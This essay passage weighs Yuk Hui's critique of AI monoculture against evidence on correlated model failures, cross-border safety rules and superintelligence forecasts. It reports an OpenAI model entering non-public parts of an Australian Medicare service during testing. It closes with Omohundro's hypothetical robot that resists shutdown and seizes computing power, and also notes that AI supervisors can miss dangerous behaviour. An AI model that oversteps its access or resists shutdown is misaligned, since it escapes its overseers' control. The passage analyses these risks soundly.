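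So models do not all express identical values. But no people took the test, so it cannot show whether any model's values resemble those of people in its home country. The researchers also kept the choices in a fixed order, and the one they counted as secular came second in 129 of the 141 items where they could tell its position. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore have looked consistently more secular.

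### Time is a river

Models may also resemble one another in the ideas they produce. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 is identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a model from Alibaba, so its answers were about as close to an American model's as to another Chinese model's. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

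Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and thought the comparison was too easy. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.11. But any two answers to the same request share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even metaphors with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, score around 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the 0.8 mark that the original study had treated as convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the convergence was real but weaker than that study suggested.

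When Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the finding, the river appeared in 90% of the original answers they could check and in 80% of a fresh set from 15 newer models. When they asked for startling imagery or told the models to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

The river is less obviously a Western habit. Heraclitus used a river to describe constant change, but Confucius is also said to have remarked beside a river that everything passes like this, day and night. Models may repeat the image because people everywhere do. Neither study has a human baseline that could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers to three requests, but set them aside because they suspected that most came from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language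 Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wenger and Kenett that compared people with models on creative tasks and found the models' answers much more alike than the people's. This suggests that models narrow the range of human ideas, which should worry Hui, but it doesn't suggest that they narrow it to one civilisation's ideas.

### What people build AI to do

Hui would look for mono-technology in AI's purpose more than in its metaphors. The closest evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who point out that developers have converged on one kind of product, a chatbot that presents itself as a single friendly assistant and gives users a finished answer. Hundreds of millions of people use AI this way every week. Ghosh and colleagues trace this form to help desks, messaging apps, search engines and customer service. They contrast it with online games, whose players take on different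 roles and rewrite the game world's rules, and with an art project in which users build a simulation meant to raise questions.

Programming tools have converged too. DeepSeek designed V4 for agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. It advertised that V4 works with Claude Code, a programming tool from its American competitor Anthropic. Programmers can therefore use the Chinese model in place of an American one.

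These observations fit Hui's diagnosis better than the similarities in architecture do, because no law of nature requires AI to take the form of a helpful assistant. But Ghosh and colleagues describe their review as selective, and they did not count products or compare countries. AI products that share a form can also be used for different purposes, just as people used the telephone both to order coal and to propose marriage.

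### Five systems

Even if AI is converging, more diversity would not necessarily make it safer. Suppose each of five AI systems has a 5% chance of a grave failure during some period. The risk of catastrophe depends on how many failures it takes to cause one and on whether the systems tend to fail together.

| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | Failures are independent | Failures are perfectly correlated |
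|---|---|---|
| Any one system fails | 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23% | 5% |
| All five systems fail | 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million | 5% |

With perfect correlation, the five systems all fail together or not at all, so the risk of catastrophe is 5% whether it takes one failure or five. Compared with independent failures, sameness cuts the risk from 23% to 5% when one failure is enough, but makes catastrophe about 160,000 times more likely when all five must fail.

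Real systems lie somewhere in between. Suppose that one time in ten a common cause makes all five succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they fail independently. The chance that all five fail is about 0.5%, 16,000 times higher than with full independence. The chance that at least one fails is still 21%. So a small amount of correlation removes most of the protection that backups provide but does little to reduce the risk when a single failure is enough to cause harm.

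In every case there is an average of one quarter of a system failure per period, but correlated failures happen at the same time. If five countries' hospital systems all failed on the same day, the harm might be much more than five times that of a single failure, because neighbours could not help as they could if the failures came in different years.

### How often models fail together

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many people rely on the same or very similar algorithms, as farmers in a region might all plant one crop. In the extreme case, many institutions use a single model, so its errors are perfectly correlated across them, according to the summary of earlier theory in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters would.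 When the ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, they got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one copy got alone.

Choosing models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random picks would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for shared company and architecture, so better models may be less useful as backups for one another.

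These figures cover only cases in which both models had already failed. They show that models fail in the same way, which matters when people treat agreement as a sign of truth. But the five-system model depends on the chance that one model fails when another does, which these figures don't give.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a more serious problem. Models may agree because some questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both miss the hardest questions on an exam. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the questions, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they also found that this correction can hide a real monoculture. If all the models in a study are alike, a question they all get wrong will look hard even if a different kind of model could answer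 it easily. For the 72 models in one of their main datasets, the researchers could not tell whether the agreement came from question difficulty or from a real monoculture.

If five models meant to back each other up all miss the same tumour, the patient is equally badly off whether they failed because they are alike or because the scan was hard to read. But the cause affects the remedy. The hospital should buy a different model if the five are too alike, whereas it needs a better scan or a doctor if the case was hard.

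### When diversity makes AI safer

Pathogens are the clearest case in which one failure may be enough, because four well-behaved models could not undo the damage done by a fifth. The risk depends mainly on how many such systems exist and how reliable each one is. Going from five independent systems to ten would raise it from 23% to 40%, while cutting each system's chance of failure to 1% would lower the risk for five to about 5%. Technodiversity could therefore increase this risk if it produced more systems of the same power and reliability. Hui could answer that he wants people to build machines with different aims, and that a model for reading herbal prescriptions is a poor tool for making a pathogen. That is a fair answer, but it holds only if the powerful systems are not also built.

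Backups and checks, by contrast, benefit from difference. A hospital that has two models read each scan wants the second to catch what the first misses. Developers also use AI models to grade other models, and Kim and colleagues found that a grader gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. An AI that supervises other AI could miss dangerous behaviour in the same way, so it helps to choose a supervisor whose weaknesses differ from those of the models it supervises.

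For job seekers, hiring resembles the all-must-fail case, because one employer's mistake does little harm if another corrects it. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool, about 20% got none.

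Some of those applicants may have been rightly excluded as unsuitable, since all the firms were filling the same job. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that a shared model can help applicants on average, because those who receive several offers can choose among them. But an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects is shut out of every firm that relies on it, as is a borrower wrongly rejected by a system that every bank uses.

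The five-system model doesn't fit culture well. If every chatbot gave the same advice about marriage, people would lose something even if nothing failed, because the sameness itself would be the harm. Hui worries mostly about losses of this kind, and pluralistic alignment is meant to reduce some of them. They are good reasons for diversity, but they should not be treated as being as urgent as a pandemic.

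Protecting people from correlated failures requires systems that make different mistakes, which is not quite the diversity Hui wants, because the makers of those systems could all share one cosmology. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. Banks could use different models and give a borrower several real chances without changing the purpose of lending. Conversely, a Confucian model and a Catholic one could inherit the same error from the same training data.

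A different chip can add one kind of diversity without the other. Hui would probably see nothing new in a Chinese copy of Nvidia's software. But if a flaw in Nvidia's software stopped every model that depended on it, a hospital running its model on Huawei's chips could keep treating patients, even if that model answered questions about divorce exactly as an American one would.

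## Which safety rules can be shared without a shared worldview

A hospital in Shanghai and one in Chicago could run different models on different chips and still follow the same rule about reporting failures. Whether they could do so without sharing a worldview depends on the rule. Four questions help to sort one rule from another:

- What outcome should the rule prevent?
- How can anyone measure that outcome, or the danger of it?
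- Who enforces the rule?
- Why does the outcome matter?

A devout Muslim may support a legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol because he thinks drinking is wrong, and his secular neighbour may support it because she is afraid of crashes. They can share the rule without agreeing on whether drinking is wrong, because both can recognise a crash, a breath test gives a number, and the same police officer can stop either of them. A rule about drinking at home would be much harder for them to agree on, because only one of them thinks there is any harm to prevent.

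The breath test suggests that the pluralists' approach works only when people can recognise the harm, measure it and accept an enforcer without first agreeing on why the harm matters. Three possible rules for AI meet this condition to different degrees.

| Question | Ban on AI help with biological weapons | Duty to test models and report incidents | Rule on AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome to avoid | Mass illness and death | Serious failures that others hear about too late | Dependence on a machine, and damage to human relationships |
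| Measure | How much a model helps someone make a weapon | Agreed thresholds for tests and for incidents | Disputed, since loneliness and family contact can point different ways |
| Enforcer | National authorities, with weak international checks | Authorities whose reports other countries can believe | National regulators |
| Must people agree on why it matters? | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Partly |

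### Biological weapons

Officials in Beijing and Sacramento describe this danger in similar terms. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), warns of a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. China Daily quotes the framework's warning that extremists or terrorists could use AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons.

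The same month, California adopted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon comes first on the law's list of ways this could happen. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists these weapons among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess.

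They agree less about measurement. The Chinese drafters propose keeping sensitive weapons data out of training. OpenAI, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, asks whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. California's definition refers to expert-level assistance. A model trained without weapons data could meet the first standard and still fail another if it could work out the missing steps from ordinary biology. Virologists and engineers can study that possibility without discussing Heaven or human dignity.

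Some disagreements would remain. The knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen can also help someone make a vaccine, and a country with few virologists may want that help more than it fears misuse. But both sides would still count the same deaths as harms. If the rule denies the help to everyone, they also don't have to agree on who is an extremist, which governments often dispute.

None of these documents is a ban, though. The Chinese framework is guidance, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The two governments agree much more on the danger than on what developers must do about it.

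The history of biological weapons also suggests that countries can agree on an aim more easily than on how to enforce it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 now binds nearly every country, including the United States and China. Both the Soviet Union and the United States understood the danger of these weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing partly that inspectors would put national security and business secrets at risk without catching cheats.

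### Testing models and reporting incidents

Several governments now require developers to look for dangers and report what goes wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds similar laws in New York and Illinois. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports on a draft federal bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

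China also requires safety assessments for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must send an assessment to its provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done so.

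However, a model can be "safe" in one country for reasons that are irrelevant in another. The Chinese rules prohibit content that incites subversion or violates socialist core values, along with content that encourages suicide. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Communist Party has kept its focus on "information content risks" even as its advisers have turned to catastrophic risks. An American regulator would have no reason to accept a Chinese certificate that covered all of these together. The two countries would do better to exchange results on particular dangers, such as help with pathogens, and leave out the political tests.

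Even then, each side would have to believe the other's results. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find when they use their models internally. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially, which may encourage them to be honest with the state, but it also means a regulator in Beijing can't check them.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents to each other (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, cited in the same article, warns that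 without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

How much a message through the channel would help depends on how far the receiving government trusts the sender. Suppose an AI agent from one country shuts down part of another's power grid, and the second government thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. The first government then reports an accident. Assume it would send that message after 90% of accidents. If it would also send it after 90% of attacks, the message is useless, and the chance that the shutdown was an attack stays at 50%. If it would send it after only 10% of attacks, the chance falls to 10%.

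This can work even if the two governments have different philosophies. The receiving government needs some reason to think that a lie would be difficult or would hurt the sender, such as computer logs that its own engineers can inspect or a record of honest reports about smaller failures. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before an emergency.

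Whether an incident gets reported depends heavily on the threshold. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Most of the incidents that California requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so this one would probably not have qualified. Australians had the most obvious interest in hearing about it, but they would not have been told through a line between Washington and Beijing.

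### AI companions and care for old people

Rules on AI companions in China and the United States address some of the same worries. The Chinese rules, in force since July 2026, require providers to make clear that users are talking to an AI and, every two hours, to remind those who show signs of dependence how long they have been using it. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires providers to give children a reminder at least every three hours. Both require providers to act when a user seems suicidal.

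China and California differ on whom to involve. In China, a provider that detects that a user intends to commit suicide must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. In California, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want their families to know. Whether contacting the family protects or betrays them depends partly on whether they have a right to keep their despair private from their families.

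The Chinese rules also forbid providers from damaging users' "real interpersonal relationships" or designing services that replace real social interaction. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) calls this danger "artificial intimacy". But artificial intimacy is only a danger if it displaces a genuine kind, and people disagree about what makes intimacy genuine.

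Care for old people shows the difficulty more clearly. The regulators' first draft, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), encouraged providers to develop companionship for the elderly. Seven articles later, it prohibited any service that simulates an elderly user's relatives. Latham & Watkins's article-by-article review of the final rules lists guidance, warnings and prompt help for elderly users, but no such prohibition.

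Suppose a widow in Chengdu talks every evening to a program that imitates her son, who lives in Shenzhen. After a year she is less lonely, and her son calls less often. Someone who cares mainly about how she feels would call the program a success, but someone who thinks a son owes his mother his own attention would say it had helped him neglect her. Chinese law requires adult children who live apart from elderly parents to visit or contact them often. Researchers could measure her loneliness and count his calls precisely, but they could not tell a regulator which result matters more.

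This does not set a Chinese view against a Western one. A Confucian might approve of the program because the son arranged it out of concern for her, and many Americans would find it repellent. If the Chinese regulators did drop their prohibition, they did so in under four months, much too quickly for their cosmology to have changed.

The contested rule is also the one that least needs to be global, because the widow's program doesn't endanger anyone in Chicago. According to Latham & Watkins, the Chinese rules apply to services for the public in China and probably don't reach providers abroad. Each country can try its own rule and observe the results elsewhere. Countries could still share a few parts, such as the requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

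### Who signed and who refused

Governments have met at four main AI summits since 2023, and each meeting produced a text that they could endorse or refuse.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power present | None needed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China, which attended | Little public explanation |
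| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, France and India | The United States and the United Kingdom | US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and more on national security |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first, including the United States and China | Neither of the two leading AI powers | None needed |

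The New Delhi text was the easiest to accept. Fortune (2026) describes it as nonbinding, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Vikaspedia counts 91 endorsements and says the text stresses respect for national sovereignty. As with UNESCO's recommendation, the text may have drawn many signatures partly because signing required so little.

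The refusals are more informative, because they suggest that deep cultural differences did not decide who signed. Countries changed sides. The United States signed twice, refused once and signed again, while China signed, held back and then signed twice. American culture did not change much between Bletchley and Paris, but Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden. In Paris, China signed alongside France, while Britain and the United States refused for conflicting reasons. Vance feared too much regulation, whereas the British complained that the text was too vague.

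Officials often give strategic reasons openly. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

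The military agreement is another rule that rivals can share for different reasons, but it also needs to define more clearly which decisions it covers. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would cover an AI system choosing a single target, while the second might not.

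An unchanging culture cannot by itself explain why a government changes its vote, but it might explain differences that persist. The interests of a ruling party explain China's controls on political content better than culture does. South Korea and Taiwan share much of China's Confucian heritage, yet neither requires chatbots to uphold socialist core values. Disagreement about an imitation son is more plausibly cultural, even though it also divides people within each culture.

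The two governments use different names for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". The difference owes more to Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence" than to differences between the two civilisations. It could still matter if American officials took "SI incidents" to mean failures of the most advanced models, while Chinese officials reported failures of any AI.

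### Whether "harm" already carries a worldview

Someone who shares Hui's view could object that this test begins too late. By the time officials ask how to measure a risk, they have already decided that dangers are events with probabilities and that damage comes in units. California's threshold, for example, defines a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, so it measures people and property under the same standard. Dividing one figure by the other gives $20 million a person. The legislators did not mean this as a price, but it resembles the way of thinking Heidegger described, which treats everything as a measurable resource.

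The definition would also miss slow losses, because it covers a single incident. Hui fears such a loss when delivery apps reorganise working life or when people stop imagining other technologies. The loss of a language doesn't count either, unless people die or lose property as a result.

Even the rule on biological weapons looks less neutral when the victims are not human. For the Cree whom Hui describes, reindeer can offer themselves to a hunter out of love. If someone used an AI model to make a disease that killed only reindeer, the disease would destroy a whole set of relationships. But to meet California's threshold, it would have to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and a wild herd may be nobody's property.

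People who see reindeer as kin may count the loss of a herd as a catastrophe when others would not, but this difference does not change what a model should refuse to do. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids weapons aimed at animals as well as people. A developer who stops a model from helping anyone make dangerous pathogens would protect reindeer without needing a view about their inner lives. Seeing reindeer as kin would matter more in deciding how much research to restrict for their sake.

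Other rules can change with the worldview behind them. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, in keeping with the local Māori view of the river as an ancestor and a living whole. It also created an office of two people to speak for the river, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in it and one by the government. If a company wanted to cool an AI data centre with water from the Whanganui, these two people could object on the river's behalf even if no town downstream went short. They would have no harm to report under a rule that covered only deaths, injuries and property damage.

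The objection is strongest against rules that have to list which harms count, and weakest where nearly every worldview condemns the harm. Universalists can accept the remedy, which is for legislators to add overlooked harms to the list. The definition would be ontological flattening only if the people it overlooked had no way to challenge it. But Māori petitioned and sued for more than a century before New Zealand passed its law, and a community facing a data centre next year may not have time for such a long challenge.

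## Whether superintelligence is a destination for all of humanity

Hui complains that people describe superintelligence as the destination of all humanity, when he sees it as one region's idea of the future. Challenges that work slowly help only while decisions remain open, and some forecasters think AI could outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### Hui's objection to a single future

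The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the *singularity* in a 2005 book. It is a supposed point at which self-improving machines make progress too fast for humans to foresee or direct. Kurzweil predicted it for 2045 and expected people to merge with their machines. Hui told Gardels that he opposes the "unified global system" he associates with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and he called the singularity "quintessentially Western". He would rather people start from many places than converge on one.

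Hui connects this with different ideas of time. Hegel thought knowledge advances towards an absolute, a final state that leaves nothing outside it. Hui told Gardels that such an absolute is hard to find in Chinese thought. He said Daoists see no sense in asking what the endpoint is, because there is always something beyond it. He therefore considers Chinese thought "less teleological" than Western thought, meaning less inclined to explain things by a goal towards which they move.

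But China has also had prophets of a new age. In 184 CE the Yellow Turbans, a movement inspired by Daoism, rebelled against the Han dynasty and proclaimed that the blue heaven had died and a yellow heaven would replace it. Hui could answer that they expected a new cycle rather than the end of history. He also admits that generalisations on this scale have exceptions.

In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui adds a political argument. Thiel had written that the modern West "has lost faith in itself", and Hui thinks Thiel hopes to restore the West's glory by accelerating technology. Hui also argues that belief in progress towards the singularity places the whole planet on a single timeline. On that timeline, a country that wants a different kind of technology seems merely to be behind the others.

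### The eschatology of machines

Hui's fullest discussion of the subject is *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (Hui, 2023), which appeared in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eschatology is the branch of theology concerned with the end of the world. Hui argues that people have fitted AI into an old story about the end times, and that this story stops them from understanding AI.

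Hui begins with Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who studied under Heidegger. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Löwith argued that modern philosophers of history kept the plot of the Bible after they stopped relying on God. In that plot, history happens once and moves in one direction, towards an end that gives it meaning. Hegel and others moved the end inside history, where human reason could reach it. Hui adds that the end can be the return of Christ or the human being who becomes a god.

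Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, objected in the 1960s that this makes the modern age look illegitimate, as if it had stolen everything important from the Church. He thought Löwith had missed that people who await the end times expect something to break into history from outside, whereas people who believe in progress extrapolate from what is already happening.

Hui accepts much of Löwith's diagnosis, but he also borrows Blumenberg's objection that calling modernity disguised theology hides what is new about it. He argues that treating AI as the end of the world likewise hides what is new about AI, which for him is recursivity, the ability of a machine to correct itself in a loop.

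Hui thinks the fear of AI comes largely from an older picture of machines that imitate humans and then replace them. Simondon observed that artisans with simple tools stood at the centre of production, while modern information machines do much of the organising themselves. People who still imagine themselves at the centre panic when they find they are not. Technology companies encourage the panic by announcing the end of one job after another. Hui compares the result to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's account of an alcoholic, for whom each drink justifies the next and who may stop only after a disaster.

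Hui makes three proposals for getting out of the loop:

- *Suspend the stereotypes instead of the development of AI.* He wants a "culture of prosthesis", in which a machine extends what its users can do and does not compete with them. He suggests drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, who judges development by what people are able to do and be.
- *Understand machines as they are.* People could then fit them into different ways of life and maintain biodiversity, noodiversity and technodiversity.
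- *Give up the apocalyptic view of history.* Hui includes secular versions such as Francis Fukuyama's "end of history". He hopes this would free people to experiment with ethical ways of living with machines.

The wording of the proposal about stereotypes matters because it came three months after the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month halt to some AI training. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley ignored the call. Hui, though critical of Silicon Valley, did not want a halt either.

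He argues that superintelligence will not arrive soon, that the idea of it comes from religious history, and that people should refuse to pursue it. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

### How near it is

In 2023 Hui wrote that "so far, the singularity remains a myth", and that presenting it as the near future was misleading and harmful. He thought machines reflected only formally and could not yet deal with content.

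The best evidence on timing now comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

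Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Her estimate has four steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on how efficiently its designers use that power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up, and AI's share of it, are uncertain.
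2. Efficiency gains depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gains grow with the square root of labour. Making them 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as much labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings her to about 10 times.
4. She checks the result against informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own figure at about 12 times.

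Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

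Hui's claim about timing no longer holds up. Nobody has announced a superintelligence, but discussing one as a near-term possibility is no longer misleading. The pace is less certain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative.

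The work AI speeds up may also be the easier part. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If a shortage of new ideas turns out to be what limits progress, Cotra's extrapolation will overestimate its speed.

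In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. That history gives sceptics good reason to distrust forecasts that are only ever pushed back, but these forecasters have revised theirs in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. Nine months later, they found that AI was speeding up research sooner than the scenario had said. They could still be wrong, but they are responding to measurements.

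None of this settles whether anyone should build a superintelligence, and expecting one soon can be a reason to oppose building it. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows down, so the forecast cannot show that slowing down is impossible. They want the industry to pause and governments to reach an international agreement, because they do not think companies are on track to make such a system safe.

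### What a religious origin would prove

O’Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence to the mathematicians John von Neumann, who spoke of a singularity in the 1950s, and Irving John Good, who in the 1960s described a self-improving machine as the last invention people would need to make. He compares later writing about superintelligence to medieval theology, calling this writing brilliant and intricate but detached from how engineers were actually building AI.

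The resemblance to religion is real, and phrases like "the last invention" add to it. But Good also argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would be better than they are at designing machines. Anyone can examine that reasoning without considering Good's religious beliefs. METR's staff were in effect testing an early part of it by measuring whether AI helps people build better AI.

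An idea can resemble scripture and still be correct. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it reminded them of Genesis, but astronomers later found strong evidence that the universe had expanded from a hot, dense state.

Blumenberg's distinction separates two ideas that are often called the "singularity". Forecasters who extend a measured trend are projecting from what is already happening, which Blumenberg would call progress. People who expect an event after which nothing human will matter, or all suffering will end, are closer to awaiting the end times. Hui is right to be suspicious when a speaker moves from a graph to a promise of salvation, but that suspicion is not evidence against the trend in the graph.

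Some believers are open about the theology. In lectures in 2025, Thiel warned that the Antichrist could come to power by promising to protect the world from dangers such as AI. He was using the end times to argue against global regulation, which others support because they fear extinction. So even if both sides inherited their imagery from the Bible, we can't infer from this which policy to support.

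The fear has also spread beyond Christian countries. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Hui might say that Chinese scientists picked up these fears along with the technology. Perhaps they did, but a warning about deception does not depend on a belief in Providence.

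A religious origin could still explain why investors and engineers committed to superintelligence long before they had good evidence that they could build it. O'Sullivan thinks the prophecy helps to fulfil itself, because money and talent go to the companies that promise superintelligence and other approaches to AI get too little of either. Hui makes a similar point about the industry's "self-fulfilling prophecy" of replacement. If they are right and superintelligence arrives in 2027 as forecast, its arrival will not prove that it was inevitable, because people's belief in it will have helped to bring it about.

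### Why different aims may lead to the same machine

The opposing case is based on incentives. Rulers almost everywhere want security and wealth, and more capable AI could bring both. A government that doesn't want it may be at the mercy of one that does.

The history Hui recounts supports this. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, he quotes Kant, who in 1795 praised China and Japan for "wisely" limiting contact with Europeans. Japan admitted only the Dutch and kept them apart from its people almost like prisoners. Hui remarks that Kant wrote too early to foresee the West using its technological advantage to defeat both countries. China lost the Opium Wars, and American warships forced Japan to open ports in 1854. The restrictions may have been wise, as Kant thought, but they failed once foreigners had better ships.

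However, a country in competition benefits from building what helps it win, which may not be the most powerful thing it could build. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, partly because its officials doubted that the weapons had much military use. A superintelligence that nobody could control would also be a poor weapon, so a race to build one makes sense only to people who expect the winner to keep control of it.

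In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined an advanced robot whose only goal was to play good chess. The robot couldn't play if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that. It would play worse if someone changed its goal, so it would have a reason to protect the goal. It would play better with more computing power, so it would have a reason to get more, even if doing so harmed other people.

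The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, now called *instrumental convergence*, in a 2012 paper. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same means. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so nobody can count on a highly intelligent machine to have wise aims.

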